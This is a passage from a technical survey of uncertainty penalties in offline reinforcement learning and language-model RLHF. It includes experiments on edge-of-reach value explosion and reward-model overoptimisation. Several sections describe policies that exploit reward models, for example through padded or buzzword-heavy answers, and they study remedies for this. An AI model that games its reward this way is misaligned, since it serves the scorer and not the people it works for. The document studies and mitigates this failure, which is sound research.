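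MOPO and MOReL both take a maximum over the ensemble, so a published $\lambda$ gives a stronger penalty when it is reused with more networks. Adding networks strengthens the minimum score's penalty too. The pooled standard deviation changed much less with the number of networks.

### Penalising disagreement about value

All these estimates measure uncertainty about the next state, although the lemma says that what matters is uncertainty about its value. MOBILE, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the second more directly. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, list its penalty as the standard deviation of the value targets that the members of the ensemble produce. For member $i$, the target is

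$$y_i = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \text{member } i}\left[Q(s', \pi(s'))\right]$$

where $Q$ is the critic's estimate. If the members agree about the value of what comes next, the penalty is small even if they predict different states.

Suppose two ensemble members predict positions for a robot's foot that are one centimetre apart. In the middle of a platform, the critic gives both positions a value of 80, so the targets agree and there is almost no penalty. At the edge, one position is on the platform and worth 80, while the other is off it and worth 0, so the targets differ by 79. MOPO's penalty could be the same in both places.

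This penalty estimates the quantity $G$ in the lemma, so it doesn't need the factor of $R/(1-\gamma)$ that made the theoretical penalty so large. But the critic must be accurate. If it wrongly gives both positions at the edge a value of 80, MOBILE won't detect the danger.

Sims and colleagues compare the methods on the later version of D4RL, where MOBILE averages 80.0 over the 12 datasets and MOPO averages 70.3. This gap of about 10 points is a fairer measure of progress than the gap between 80.0 and the 36.7 in the original MOPO paper.

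### Failure inside a perfect model

Sims and colleagues tested whether model error is the only problem by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged. If it were the only problem, a better model should lead to a better policy, and a perfect model should need no penalty. The true dynamics of these robots involve no uncertainty, so the penalties of MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE all become zero.

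The table gives D4RL scores. The last column is for a remedy called RAVL, which the next paragraphs explain.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
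| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

According to the paper's abstract, existing methods "completely fail" with the true dynamics. This is accurate for Walker2d, where every score fell below 8, but too strong for HalfCheetah, where two of the three scores hardly changed.

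The cause is the short imagined trajectories. The critic learns by moving its estimate for a state and action towards a target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))$$

This update improves the estimate at $s$ by using the estimate at $s'$, which it does not correct. Normally $s'$ is also the start of another step, so its estimate gets corrected too. But the last state of an imagined trajectory has no step after it. If no policy can reach that state sooner, it appears in the training data only as $s'$. Sims and colleagues call it an edge-of-reach state.

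Suppose an agent moves along a line by at most one unit per step. The dataset contains positions 0 to 10, and each imagined trajectory starts at one of them and lasts five steps. The agent can reach position 15 only on the last step, so training never corrects the critic's estimate there. If the true value of position 15 is 50 but the critic estimates 1,000, the target for moving from 14 to 15 is about 940 too high. The error shrinks by only 1% with each step back towards the data, so it is still about 900 at position 10, and the policy learns to head for position 15. Longer trajectories would correct the estimate, because the agent would continue from position 15 and receive ordinary rewards.

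The process can also reinforce itself. A single network estimates all the values, so raising the estimates near position 15 is likely to raise the estimate at position 15 too.

Several results support this explanation over model error. Without a penalty, the critic's estimates on Walker2d grew beyond ten billion. At a discount factor of 0.99, rewards would have to be around a hundred million per step to produce such estimates. The rewards inside the learned model were below 10 and almost identical to the true ones (3.96 for both on Walker2d, and 4.89 against a true 5.01 on HalfCheetah), so the policy was not finding false rewards in the model.

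Sims and colleagues then reproduced the failure in a simple two-dimensional world with an exact model. With 10-step trajectories in a 30-step task, performance rose for about 25 rounds of training. The policy then began to aim for edge-of-reach states, which it had never left, and after about 160 rounds it collapsed. The agent learned the task when the researchers supplied the correct values for these states alone, which made up only 0.4% of the states it encountered.

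Correct values aren't available in a real task, so RAVL (reach-aware value learning) lowers the doubtful ones. It removes the penalty on model uncertainty and trains an ensemble of critics, usually ten, using their lowest estimate as the target. The critics tend to disagree about edge-of-reach states, where none of them has been trained, so the lowest estimate drops most there. The model-free algorithm EDAC uses the same formula, but the effect is milder in RAVL because its critics train on the policy's own imagined actions, which leaves mainly the edge-of-reach states to penalise. EDAC's critics train on recorded actions, so the minimum penalises any action unlike those in the data.

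### What this implies about the penalty

Although RAVL does not penalise model uncertainty, it averages 77.3 on D4RL with learned models, close to MOBILE's 80.0. Sims and colleagues conclude that the older penalties had been solving the edge-of-reach problem by accident. Both model uncertainty and the number of edge-of-reach states tend to increase with distance from the dataset, so penalising uncertainty also discourages visits to edge-of-reach states.

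If Sims and colleagues are right, the benchmark scores are poor evidence that the penalty works as its proof describes. The proof assumes that training finds the best policy in the penalised model over full-length trajectories, but MOPO's trajectories on D4RL last between one and five steps. The protection may also disappear when a developer improves the model. In one experiment on Walker2d, they made the learned model more accurate by mixing its predictions with the true ones, and MOPO's performance fell even though they retuned $\lambda$ between 1 and 200.

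The case isn't complete. The correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's critics was 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on the three datasets reported, so the two overlap only in part. The experiment with true dynamics used the training procedure that MOPO and MOBILE share. MOReL trains its policy with a different algorithm, so its decline without a threshold may well have happened because the policy exploited the model. Lu and colleagues' preference for longer trajectories fits both explanations, because longer trajectories leave fewer states at the edge and also give the policy more varied practice.

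Model error is a problem in other settings. When the penalty was weak, Li and colleagues' walking robot earned high rewards inside its model but failed on the true dynamics. This differs from the pattern in which rewards are accurate but values explode. Sims and colleagues kept a penalty on model uncertainty when they trained agents from camera images, because a $\lambda$ of 10 worked better than 0 even with an ensemble of critics. They regard the two problems as separate and the two remedies as compatible.

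A developer can tell the problems apart by checking rewards and values separately. If imagined rewards are well above the true rewards for the same states and actions, the policy is exploiting the model, and a stronger penalty or more data should help. If the rewards are accurate but the critic's estimates keep rising above the highest return the task allows, longer trajectories or pessimistic critics are the better remedy. Ni and colleagues train on long trajectories with no uncertainty penalty.

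### Scores and applications in 2025 and 2026

The scores of the early algorithms are now mainly of historical interest. MOBILE passed the expert level of 100 on five of the 12 D4RL datasets, and EDAC, which has no dynamics model, averages 76.0 in the same comparison. Because the scores leave so little room for improvement and depend so much on tuning, a lead of a few points on these robots is weak evidence that one penalty is better than another.

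*VIPO* (2025) adds a measure of value inconsistency to the dynamics model's training loss, then trains the policy with MOBILE's existing penalty. Its model can also be used with MOPO and other algorithms.

*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* replaces the usual normal distributions with a model that scores how plausible each possible next state is. When an action can lead to two distinct outcomes, such as a foot gripping or slipping, the mean of a normal distribution falls between them, whereas the new model can represent both. The penalty is close to MOBILE's, except that each member of the ensemble samples several next states and averages their values before the algorithm compares members. If every member predicts an even chance of gripping (worth 10) or slipping (worth 0), each average is about 5 and the penalty is small. The penalty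 therefore reflects epistemic uncertainty rather than randomness that all the members predict. The paper reports higher D4RL scores than earlier methods, especially where the dynamics are irregular or the data sparse.

Applications have mostly remained in simulation. Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on a simulator of HIV treatment in which the agent sets the doses of two drugs. MOPO's reward was 13,485, compared with 11,709 for a model-free offline method, 15,986 for the best recorded course of treatment, and 25,716 for an agent that could experiment freely on the simulated patients.

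*Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (Shiranthika, 2021) combines MOPO with another pessimistic algorithm and trains the combined algorithm on records of colon cancer patients. The thesis compares the recommended doses with those that doctors gave, and proposes the system as an aid for junior oncologists. This comparison can show whether the recommendations look reasonable, but not whether patients would do better on them.

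In *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Physics-Informed World Model*, Liu, Xie and Xiong (2026) train automated vehicles to reduce congestion where a slip road joins a motorway. Each vehicle sees only the traffic near it, so the system first reconstructs the density and speed of traffic along the whole stretch. An ensemble trained on about a million recorded transitions then predicts how traffic will respond. Disagreement among its members lowers the imagined rewards, as in MOPO, and cuts trajectories short, as in MOReL.

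Coverage is harder with many vehicles because each vehicle's acceleration may be common in the data even though the combination never occurs there. Checking one vehicle at a time would miss this, so the ensemble has to predict the effect of the joint action. Liu and colleagues found that adding known laws of traffic flow to the training made the predictions more accurate. They tested the system only in a traffic simulator.

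## Training a language model against a penalised reward model

A language model usually trains against a frozen reward model, so it has thousands of updates to find responses that the reward model overrates.

### Where the penalty enters

Coste and colleagues follow the standard recipe, which has six steps.

1. Fine-tune a pretrained language model on example answers. A frozen copy of the result serves as the reference policy.
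2. Have this model write two responses to each of many prompts, collect a preference for each pair, and train the reward models on the preferences.
3. Let the current policy respond to a batch of prompts.
4. Score each response with every reward model, take the mean, and subtract $\lambda u$.
5. Subtract the KL penalty.
6. Update the policy with PPO and return to step 3.

The uncertainty penalty changes only step 4.

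PPO makes a response more likely if its penalised reward is higher than the critic's prediction. If the reward model is equally uncertain about every response to a prompt, the critic learns to predict the lower reward and the penalty has no lasting effect.

### The founding experiment

Coste and colleagues were the first to study whether ensembles reduce overoptimisation in language models. Like Gao and colleagues, they measured the true reward with a large "gold" model. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and their policy had 1.4 billion. The policy trained against smaller reward models, with 44 million parameters in the main runs and 7 million or 1.3 billion in others.

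The gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. Human annotators often disagree, so a second version of the data had 25% of the labels flipped. The five reward models were trained on the same data with different random seeds, which changed only the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. All five were therefore trained on the same wrong labels, and their scores for those examples could differ only if the seeds led them to fit the data differently.

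For best-of-n sampling, they drew up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 hours on A100 GPUs. They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. With correct labels, all three raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average for single reward models. With flipped labels, the improvement was up to about 75%. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation in either case, but the mean overoptimised when the labels were noisy.

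With PPO and no KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated the rest, with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the resulting policy had a clearly lower gold score. At every KL coefficient tested, the minimum and the variance penalty did at least as well as the average single reward model, and their lead was largest when the coefficient was small.

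These results held in several further tests. The cautious methods still worked with 35% of the labels flipped. When PPO ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000, with the small KL penalty, the gold score stayed close to its best, so there was no need to stop early. Four reward models did noticeably better than three, but a fifth added little. Larger reward models and more training data also helped, and the ensemble gave a further gain on top of these.

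Training several reward models and keeping only the most accurate one, to save the compute an ensemble needs, would not have worked here. The reward model with the highest loss on held-out comparisons did not overoptimise in best-of-n sampling, while some with lower losses did.

### How much of the gain came from the penalty

The 30% and 75% figures are hard to interpret because rewards learned from comparisons have no natural zero. A rise in gold score from 0.4 to 0.7 is a 75% improvement, but adding 1 to every score would make it 21%. Coste and colleagues also report win rates, which don't have this problem. These measure how often each ensemble's final responses got a higher gold score than those from a single reward model. The table gives the win rates with 25% of labels flipped. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

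| Method and size of reward models | Ensemble mean | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n, 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n sampling, averaging five reward models accounts for most of the gain, and the penalty adds 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points. With PPO, the penalty adds 7 or 8 points, and with the smallest reward models the mean alone is hardly better than a single model. The penalty would be expected to help more with PPO, because PPO can move towards responses that the original policy would almost never give, where the reward models are more likely to disagree, while best-of-n only chooses among responses the original policy already gives. The PPO figures vary by about 3.5 points depending on which single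 reward model they are compared with, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but there is a gain at both model sizes.

The experiment also made the labels wrong at random, which real annotators are not. Eisenstein and colleagues found smaller benefits with human labels.

### Combining it with the KL penalty

Zhai and colleagues argue that a KL penalty is weakest for some of the responses that most need to be penalised. Suppose a bad response has a probability of 0.2% under the reference policy and 0.1% under the current one. The logarithm in the KL penalty is then −0.69, so the response receives a small bonus. If training samples this response and the reward model overrates it, the KL penalty does not counter the error.

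Their method, UP-RLHF, therefore uses a reward of

$$\tilde r = r - \lambda(u - \bar u)$$

where $\bar u$ is the average uncertainty of all the responses seen so far. Subtracting the average keeps the penalty from lowering the general level of the rewards. A response with less uncertainty than usual gets a small bonus.

The KL term becomes a separate part of the training loss, equal to the square of the logarithm above. The square is never negative, so the bonus disappears. But minimising it raises the probability of the rare bad response back towards its reference value of 0.2%, so the uncertainty penalty still has to discourage that response.

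Zhai and colleagues tested UP-RLHF on two tasks. One was summarising Reddit posts, with a policy of 1.3 billion parameters, a reward model of 350 million and a gold model of 6 billion. When the policy maximised the mean of five LoRA reward models, it overoptimised significantly. With the penalty, uncertainty stayed moderate and the overoptimisation disappeared, in an experiment with four seeds. Both cases used the same reward models, so this comparison isolates the effect of the penalty better than the paper's headline comparison, in which UP-RLHF beats ordinary training against one fully fine-tuned reward model.

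The second task was answering questions helpfully, with a policy and reward model of 7 billion parameters each. UP-RLHF again got a higher gold score than ordinary training. The gold model was smaller, with 3 billion parameters, and was chosen because it had been trained on more data. It had not produced the reward model's training labels, so a gap between the two models' scores could reflect different training data as well as overoptimisation.

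UP-RLHF lowered the reward model's score but raised the gold score. A developer who watched only the reward model's score would have concluded that the penalty was making the policy worse.

### Penalising the average instead of each response

Subtracting uncertainty from each response's reward assumes the worst case for each response separately, but these worst cases may not be able to occur together. Suppose a policy gives two responses equally often, and the reward model's last layer represents them as (1, 1) and (1, −1). If the weight on the second feature is too high, the reward model overrates the first response and underrates the second by the same amount. These errors cancel in the policy's average reward, but separate penalties still lower that average because uncertainty about the weight increases the penalty on both responses.

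Zhang and colleagues avoid this with adversarial policy optimisation (AdvPO). An adversary picks one set of last-layer weights for all responses, from the region that the training data leaves plausible, and the policy maximises its average reward under the adversary's choice. The adversary's best choice has a simple formula. Let $g$ be the average embedding of the policy's responses, and let $b$ and $M$ be the constant and matrix in their uncertainty estimate. Then the adversary lowers the policy's average reward by

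$$b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}$$

If $b$ is 1 and $M$ is the identity matrix, each response in the example has an uncertainty of 1.41, so the ordinary penalty lowers the average reward by 1.41. The average embedding is (1, 0), so AdvPO lowers the average reward by only 1. The square root of such a quadratic form behaves like a length, and the length of an average is never more than the average of the lengths, so AdvPO's penalty can't exceed the ordinary one. However, the protection covers only the policy's average reward, not each response.

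The full method also subtracts the average embedding of a set of reference responses, such as good answers written by people, from $g$. The policy then pays only for differing from those answers on average in ways that the data says little about. Features that merely describe the prompt cancel out. The reward of each response during training is

$$r - b\,\frac{e^\top M^{-1} g}{\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}}$$

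where $e$ is that response's embedding. A response pays more if it lies in the direction in which the policy as a whole has moved away from the references. If it lies in the opposite direction, it gets a bonus.

Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter policies on human preferences, using the Reddit summaries and a set of dialogues from Anthropic. GPT-4 and human judges then compared the responses. Most of the remaining comparisons were ties.

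| Comparison | Dialogues: won–lost | Summaries: won–lost |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on each response, against PPO | 33.5%–27% | 50%–30% |
| AdvPO against PPO | 31%–20% | 75%–18% |
| AdvPO against PPO with references | 35.5%–25% | 55%–39% |
| AdvPO against penalty on each response | 36%–24.5% | 67%–30% |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without references | 36.5%–30.5% | 74%–17% |
| AdvPO against penalty from three reward models | 43%–30.5% | 77%–20% |
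| AdvPO against penalty from five LoRA models | 65.5%–19% | 84%–16% |

The ordinary penalty beat plain PPO on both tasks, so it seems to help even when people supply the labels. AdvPO's much larger lead on summaries comes largely from the reference responses. When PPO gets them too, the lead shrinks from 57 percentage points to 16. This is surprising, because with a fixed reward model, subtracting the reward of a reference response takes the same amount from every response to a prompt and can't change which policy is best. The subtraction can make training steadier, and that may be what happened. On dialogues, where the reference responses were of mixed quality, the lead is about 10 points whether or not PPO gets them.

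The results in the bottom row count against LoRA ensembles, which Zhai and colleagues had found successful. Zhang and colleagues tried one version with ordinary random seeds and another that followed the original paper, and reported whichever did better on each task. Their comparison still deserves some caution because they invented a rival method.

### Making the KL charge depend on uncertainty

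Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, tested an earlier version of the uncertainty-weighted KL penalty, which leaves the reward itself unchanged. The policy equals the reference policy at the start of training, so the penalty is zero even for a very uncertain response. The penalty appears only as the policy makes that response more likely.

They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to add up to ten tokens to the opening words of film reviews. They estimated uncertainty using ten reward heads on one shared network. They trained 40 policies with their method and 40 with ordinary PPO, adjusting the coefficients so that both groups ended equally far from the reference policy. They then scored the results with a larger reward model. Banerjee and colleagues reported a similar experiment in 2025 with 80 policies in each group. The spread in the table is the variance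 between policies, not between responses.

| | Ordinary PPO | KL charge scaled by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 2024: average reward | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| 2024: variance between policies | 0.06 | 0.012 |
| 2025: average reward | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| 2025: variance between policies | 0.076 | 0.012 |
| 2025: share of policies no better than the reference | 29% | 5% |

In both experiments, the method made the outcome of training more predictable. In the 2024 experiment it also lost most of the improvement over the reference policy, which scored 0.19, but in the 2025 experiment it lost none.

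The 2024 paper presents its method as the less risky one, but its own figures don't clearly support this. If the policies' rewards are roughly normally distributed, about 39% of the cautious policies would fall below the reference policy's 0.19, compared with 27% of the ordinary ones. The cautious policies' rewards vary less, but their average is barely above 0.19. The 2025 results don't have this problem because the average reward didn't fall.

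Banerjee and colleagues also trained two newer models, with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on rewards from prompted language models. Each prompted model gave a range of scores for a response, to represent how much people might disagree about it. The training reward was drawn at random from that range, and the midpoint counted as the true reward. Across six combinations of models, both methods gave about the same average true reward. In every combination, the cautious method lowered the share of policies that failed to beat the reference, from 36% to 7% in the best case and from 48% to 41% in the worst.

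These six tests provide little evidence about reward hacking, since a reward that is right on average contains no consistent error for a policy to exploit. The cautious policies may also simply have had a stronger KL penalty. In the algorithm as printed, the KL coefficient is 1 for ordinary policies but equals the variance for cautious ones, which is 33 for a range 20 points wide.

### Reducing the weight of doubtful scores in GRPO

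Many developers now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead of PPO. It has no critic. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

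One overrated response can distort the advantages of the whole group. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a brief, practical tip. A concise and useful response scores 8. A long one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20, which raises the group's mean to 9. The useful response gets an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one gets +1.66, so training discourages the better answer.

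Their remedy, UARM, gives less weight to doubtful scores. The reward model predicts quantiles, and the width of the resulting interval gives a noise variance $v_i$ for each response. The method estimates how much of the variation in the group is real by subtracting the average noise:

$$S = \max(0,\ \sigma^2 - \bar v) + \text{a small constant}$$

It then uses the advantage

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{S}{S+v_i}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sqrt S}$$

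The first factor is close to 1 for a reliable score and close to 0 for a very noisy one.

To compare this with ordinary subtraction, suppose the other two responses in the example score 5.5 and 2.5, which fits the paper's figures. Suppose also that the noise has a standard deviation of 10 for the padded response and 1 for the others.

| | Useful (8) | Second (5.5) | Third (2.5) | Padded (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
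| Ordinary GRPO | −0.15 | −0.53 | −0.98 | 1.66 |
| UARM | −0.22 | −0.77 | −1.44 | 0.40 |
| Subtracting one standard deviation | 0.40 | −0.40 | −1.36 | 1.36 |
| Subtracting two standard deviations | 1.44 | 0.41 | −0.83 | −1.03 |

UARM greatly weakens the push towards the padded response. However, the group mean remains 9 and the new weight can shrink an advantage but never change its sign, so the useful response still has a negative advantage. Subtracting the uncertainty before computing the mean lowers the mean as well, so the useful response scores above it. The plain penalty therefore looks like the better fix for this failure.

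The formula for the noise also seems to contain an error. It divides the full width of a 90% interval by 1.64, but in a normal distribution that interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide. The formula therefore gives twice the standard deviation and four times the variance. The average noise can then easily exceed the variation in the group. When it does, $S$ falls to the small constant, all the advantages shrink to nearly zero, and the policy learns almost nothing from that prompt.

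According to the abstract, UARM reduces reward hacking and improves the trained policy, but the reported experiments test only the reward model. On the half of the test responses where it was most confident, its predictions explained 54%, 79% and 99% of the variation in the true ratings on three datasets, compared with 53%, 77% and 96% for the best rival. Pan and colleagues leave tests of policy training to future work and warn that the intervals may become unreliable as the policy moves away from the data used to calibrate them.

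### Image generators

GRPO has spread quickly to models that generate images and video. In *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, Liu, He and Li (2026) count more than 200 papers since mid-2025 and consider reward models for images more open to hacking than those for text.

These generators turn random noise into a picture over dozens of small steps. Flow-GRPO, the first method of this kind, adds randomness to the steps so that one prompt produces a group of different pictures. A reward model scores only the finished picture, and every step gets the same advantage. A penalty subtracted from that score would therefore discourage all the steps equally, including those that had nothing to do with the part of the picture that made the score uncertain.

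After each step in generating a picture, DenseGRPO estimates what the finished picture will look like, scores the estimate, and credits the step with the change in score. Early estimates probably look unlike the finished pictures that a reward model usually learns from, so measuring the reward model's uncertainty might be especially useful at those steps.

Another variant, Multi-GRPO, standardises several rewards separately within the group and adds the resulting advantages. A developer could treat negative uncertainty as one of these rewards, and λ would then no longer depend on the units of the reward or the uncertainty. But standardising also magnifies trivial differences. If four pictures have uncertainties of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, the last is 1.7 standard deviations above the mean and would get a heavy penalty for almost no extra uncertainty.

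### Pessimism without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on the comparisons themselves. It relies on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which one can invert to find the reward that any policy implies:

$$r(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} + \text{a constant for the prompt}$$

DPO substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry model, where the constant cancels, and adjusts the policy to make the implied rewards fit the annotators' choices. It produces no separate score to subtract a penalty from, but it can still overoptimise because the implied reward can be wrong.

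Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, build the pessimism into the policy. Their method, PEPO, divides the comparisons into separate parts and trains one LoRA policy on each. It then takes the lowest reward that any of these policies implies. Putting that minimum back into the formula for the best policy cancels the reference probability, which leaves

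$$\pi_{\text{out}}(a\mid s) \propto \min_k \pi_k(a\mid s)$$

apart from a correction that puts the policies on a common scale for each prompt. The final policy gives a response often only if every member of the ensemble would. For example, suppose that one member gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and another gives them 10%, 30% and 60%. The minimums are 10%, 30% and 20%, which rescale to 17%, 50% and 33%. B wins although neither member ranks it first.

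The rescaling requires a sum over all possible responses, which nobody can compute, but PEPO can sample without it. One member proposes a response, and PEPO accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that member's probability. In the example, PEPO accepts 60% of proposals. This takes more attempts when the members disagree more, so the main experiments use a faster approximation that applies the minimum to each token in turn.

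Barla and colleagues prove that when prompts and responses are few enough to list in a table, PEPO needs the data to cover only one good policy. Unlike earlier versions of DPO with such a guarantee, it doesn't require knowing how the responses in the dataset were produced. The proof requires many more ensemble members than the experiments use. Even with one prompt and ten possible responses, it requires 27 for 95% confidence, while the experiments did best with two or three.

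The experiments compared DPO and PEPO on several models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and one of 34 billion, all trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose responses come from many language models. Each trained policy was scored by how often its answers beat the initial model's on AlpacaEval 2, a set of instructions. DPO's win rate rose for a few passes through the data and then fell substantially, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. The DPO policy with the lowest loss on held-out comparisons was not the one with the highest win rate.

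At the best point in training, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons with a Llama model and 87.2% with a Mistral model. χ²PO, which penalises distance from the reference policy more strictly, won 70.7% and 82.8%. DPO combined with ordinary fine-tuning on example answers won 69.7% and 72.4%. Adding members to the ensemble made the 7-billion-parameter policies worse because each member had less data.

PEPO also has practical drawbacks. Generating text is slower than with DPO because every member has to run. The result is a rule for combining several policies instead of a single network, so a developer can't train it further, and PEPO suits the last stage of training better than an earlier one.

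### How the resulting policies differ

The policy trained with the variance penalty differs most visibly in giving shorter answers. Coste and colleagues show how several policies answer a request for the airport closest to Seattle. The policy trained with PPO on a single reward model names the right airport and then repeats, in slightly different words, that it is a major hub for airlines and a popular destination. The reward model had apparently learned to favour long answers regardless of their content. The answer from the policy trained with the penalty is much less repetitive.

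However, it is no more accurate. It puts the airport about 70 miles east of the city, and the policy trained on the minimum gives a distance of 43 miles. The airport is actually about 14 miles south of the city. The penalty also left some of the padding. When asked for an analogy for cloud computing, the same policy wrote four times in one paragraph that users can access their data quickly and easily.

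Penalised policies also tend to stay closer to the reference policy, even though the penalty doesn't measure that distance. In the summarisation task, UP-RLHF reached a higher gold score than ordinary training at a smaller KL divergence. AdvPO also kept the divergence small, while PPO moved further away and its gold score fell. One would expect this if uncertainty grows with distance from the reference policy's usual responses.

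The variety of responses depends more on the KL coefficient than on the uncertainty penalty. When one response has a reward 0.1 higher than another, the optimal policy makes it about 1.6 times as likely relative to the other as it was before training, if the coefficient is 0.2, the value needed with a single reward model. At 0.01, which was enough with an ensemble, the factor is about 22,000. PPO usually stops well short of the optimal policy, but a lower coefficient still clearly favours less variety. A developer who adds an uncertainty penalty and relaxes the KL penalty in return may therefore get better but less varied responses.

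## When the penalty makes an agent too cautious

If the penalty is too strong, a walking robot may stand still and a language model may give only safe, ordinary answers. Lowering λ reduces this caution but also brings back the errors the penalty was meant to prevent. It helps to find out first why the agent avoids good behaviour, because some causes can be fixed without changing λ.

### Good actions that are rare in the data

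Ni and colleagues illustrate the simplest cause with a two-armed bandit. Every recorded pull is of the first arm, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. They trained an ensemble of reward models on these records. The models all predict an average reward of about 0.5 for the first arm, but their predictions for the second arm vary about ten times as much.

Suppose the two arms' uncertainties are 0.03 and 0.3. At λ = 2, the first arm's penalised reward is 0.44. Even if the second arm gave a reward of 1 on every pull, its penalised reward would be only 0.4, so the agent never tries it. Trying it would not reduce the penalty either, because the ensemble doesn't learn from new pulls. The guarantee for fixed data is that the loss is at most $2u(a^*)$, which is 0.6 here, more than the agent could lose.

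Ni and colleagues compared this agent with one that has no penalty but remembers its earlier pulls and trains on bandits drawn from the ensemble. The unseen arm is better in some of these bandits and worse in others, so the agent learns to try it for a while and then commit to whichever arm gives more reward. Suppose the trial takes 10 of 100 pulls and always identifies the better arm. If the unseen arm gives 0.9 per pull, the agent gets a total of 90 instead of 50. If it gives 0.1, the agent gets 46. In the paper's tests, the agent likewise lost slightly when the unseen arm was worse and gained a lot when it was better.

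One sign that the penalty is making an agent too cautious is that the policy never chooses a rare action with above-average results in the data. A few good results may be luck, which the penalty guards against, so collecting more examples of the action is safer than lowering λ for all actions. If the action never appears in the data, the problem can only be found by trying the action.

A penalty can also rule out good actions that the agent has tried only in its learned model. In *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), test performance on two running tasks was noticeably lower with a penalty weight of 5.0 than with 0.5 or 1.0. According to the paper, the strong penalty discouraged useful behaviour inside the learned model. A third task was much less sensitive to the weight.

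### Penalties that add up

An agent that earns 1 at every step, with an uncertainty of 0.6, has a penalised reward of $1 - 0.6\lambda$ per step, which is negative when λ is above 1.67. At λ = 2, the best policy under the penalised reward is to fall over on the first step, because that ends the episode with a total of −0.2, while walking well for 100 steps gives −20 before discounting.

A well-known version of this problem occurs in adversarial imitation learning, where the agent's reward comes from a network that scores how closely its behaviour resembles an expert's. One common formula makes that reward negative everywhere. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes how agents trained on it tend to end the episode as soon as possible, because the reward after the end counts as zero.

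A penalised agent with this problem has shorter episodes as λ rises. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes a three-state test that a developer could adapt. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. A sound algorithm should keep moving in the version where every reward is +1, and end the episode in the version where every reward is −1. The developer could add an uncertainty of 0.6 to each step of the +1 version and check whether a given λ makes the agent end the episode.

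One remedy is to give the state after a failure its own reward, as MOReL does with HALT. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) learns such a reward from the data instead of fixing it in advance. If the agent receives $r_{\text{end}}$ at every step after the end, ending the episode is worth an extra

$$\frac{\gamma\, r_{\text{end}}}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 and λ = 2, walking forever is worth −20. An $r_{\text{end}}$ of −0.2 makes falling over equally bad, and anything lower makes it worse. In the paper's experiments, using this formula directly in training was much less stable than adding the extra state and letting the algorithm learn its value. The penalty for ending an episode should also apply only to failures, because penalising an agent for reaching its goal would discourage success.

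Another remedy is to subtract the average uncertainty $\bar u$ from $u$, as Zhai and colleagues do for language models. When every step has an uncertainty of 0.6, the penalty vanishes and the agent again receives a reward of 1 per step for walking. But this can create the opposite problem in a task with many steps. Suppose an agent receives a reward of $-0.1$ per step until it reaches a goal, and its uncertainty is only 0.2 in a familiar corner of the maze. With λ = 2 and an average uncertainty of 0.6, it receives $-0.1 + 2 \times 0.4 = 0.7$ for every step it spends in that corner, so it may never leave.

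In tasks that the agent cannot end, accumulated penalties can also lead it to do nothing. If a robot earns 10 for finishing a 50-step walk and the uncertainty is 0.1 per step, the penalties total 5 at λ = 1 and 15 at λ = 3. At λ = 3, the robot does better by standing still if the model's uncertainty about that state is low. When errors at different steps are largely independent, a penalty on the uncertainty of the whole return would be much smaller than this sum.

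### Randomness mistaken for ignorance

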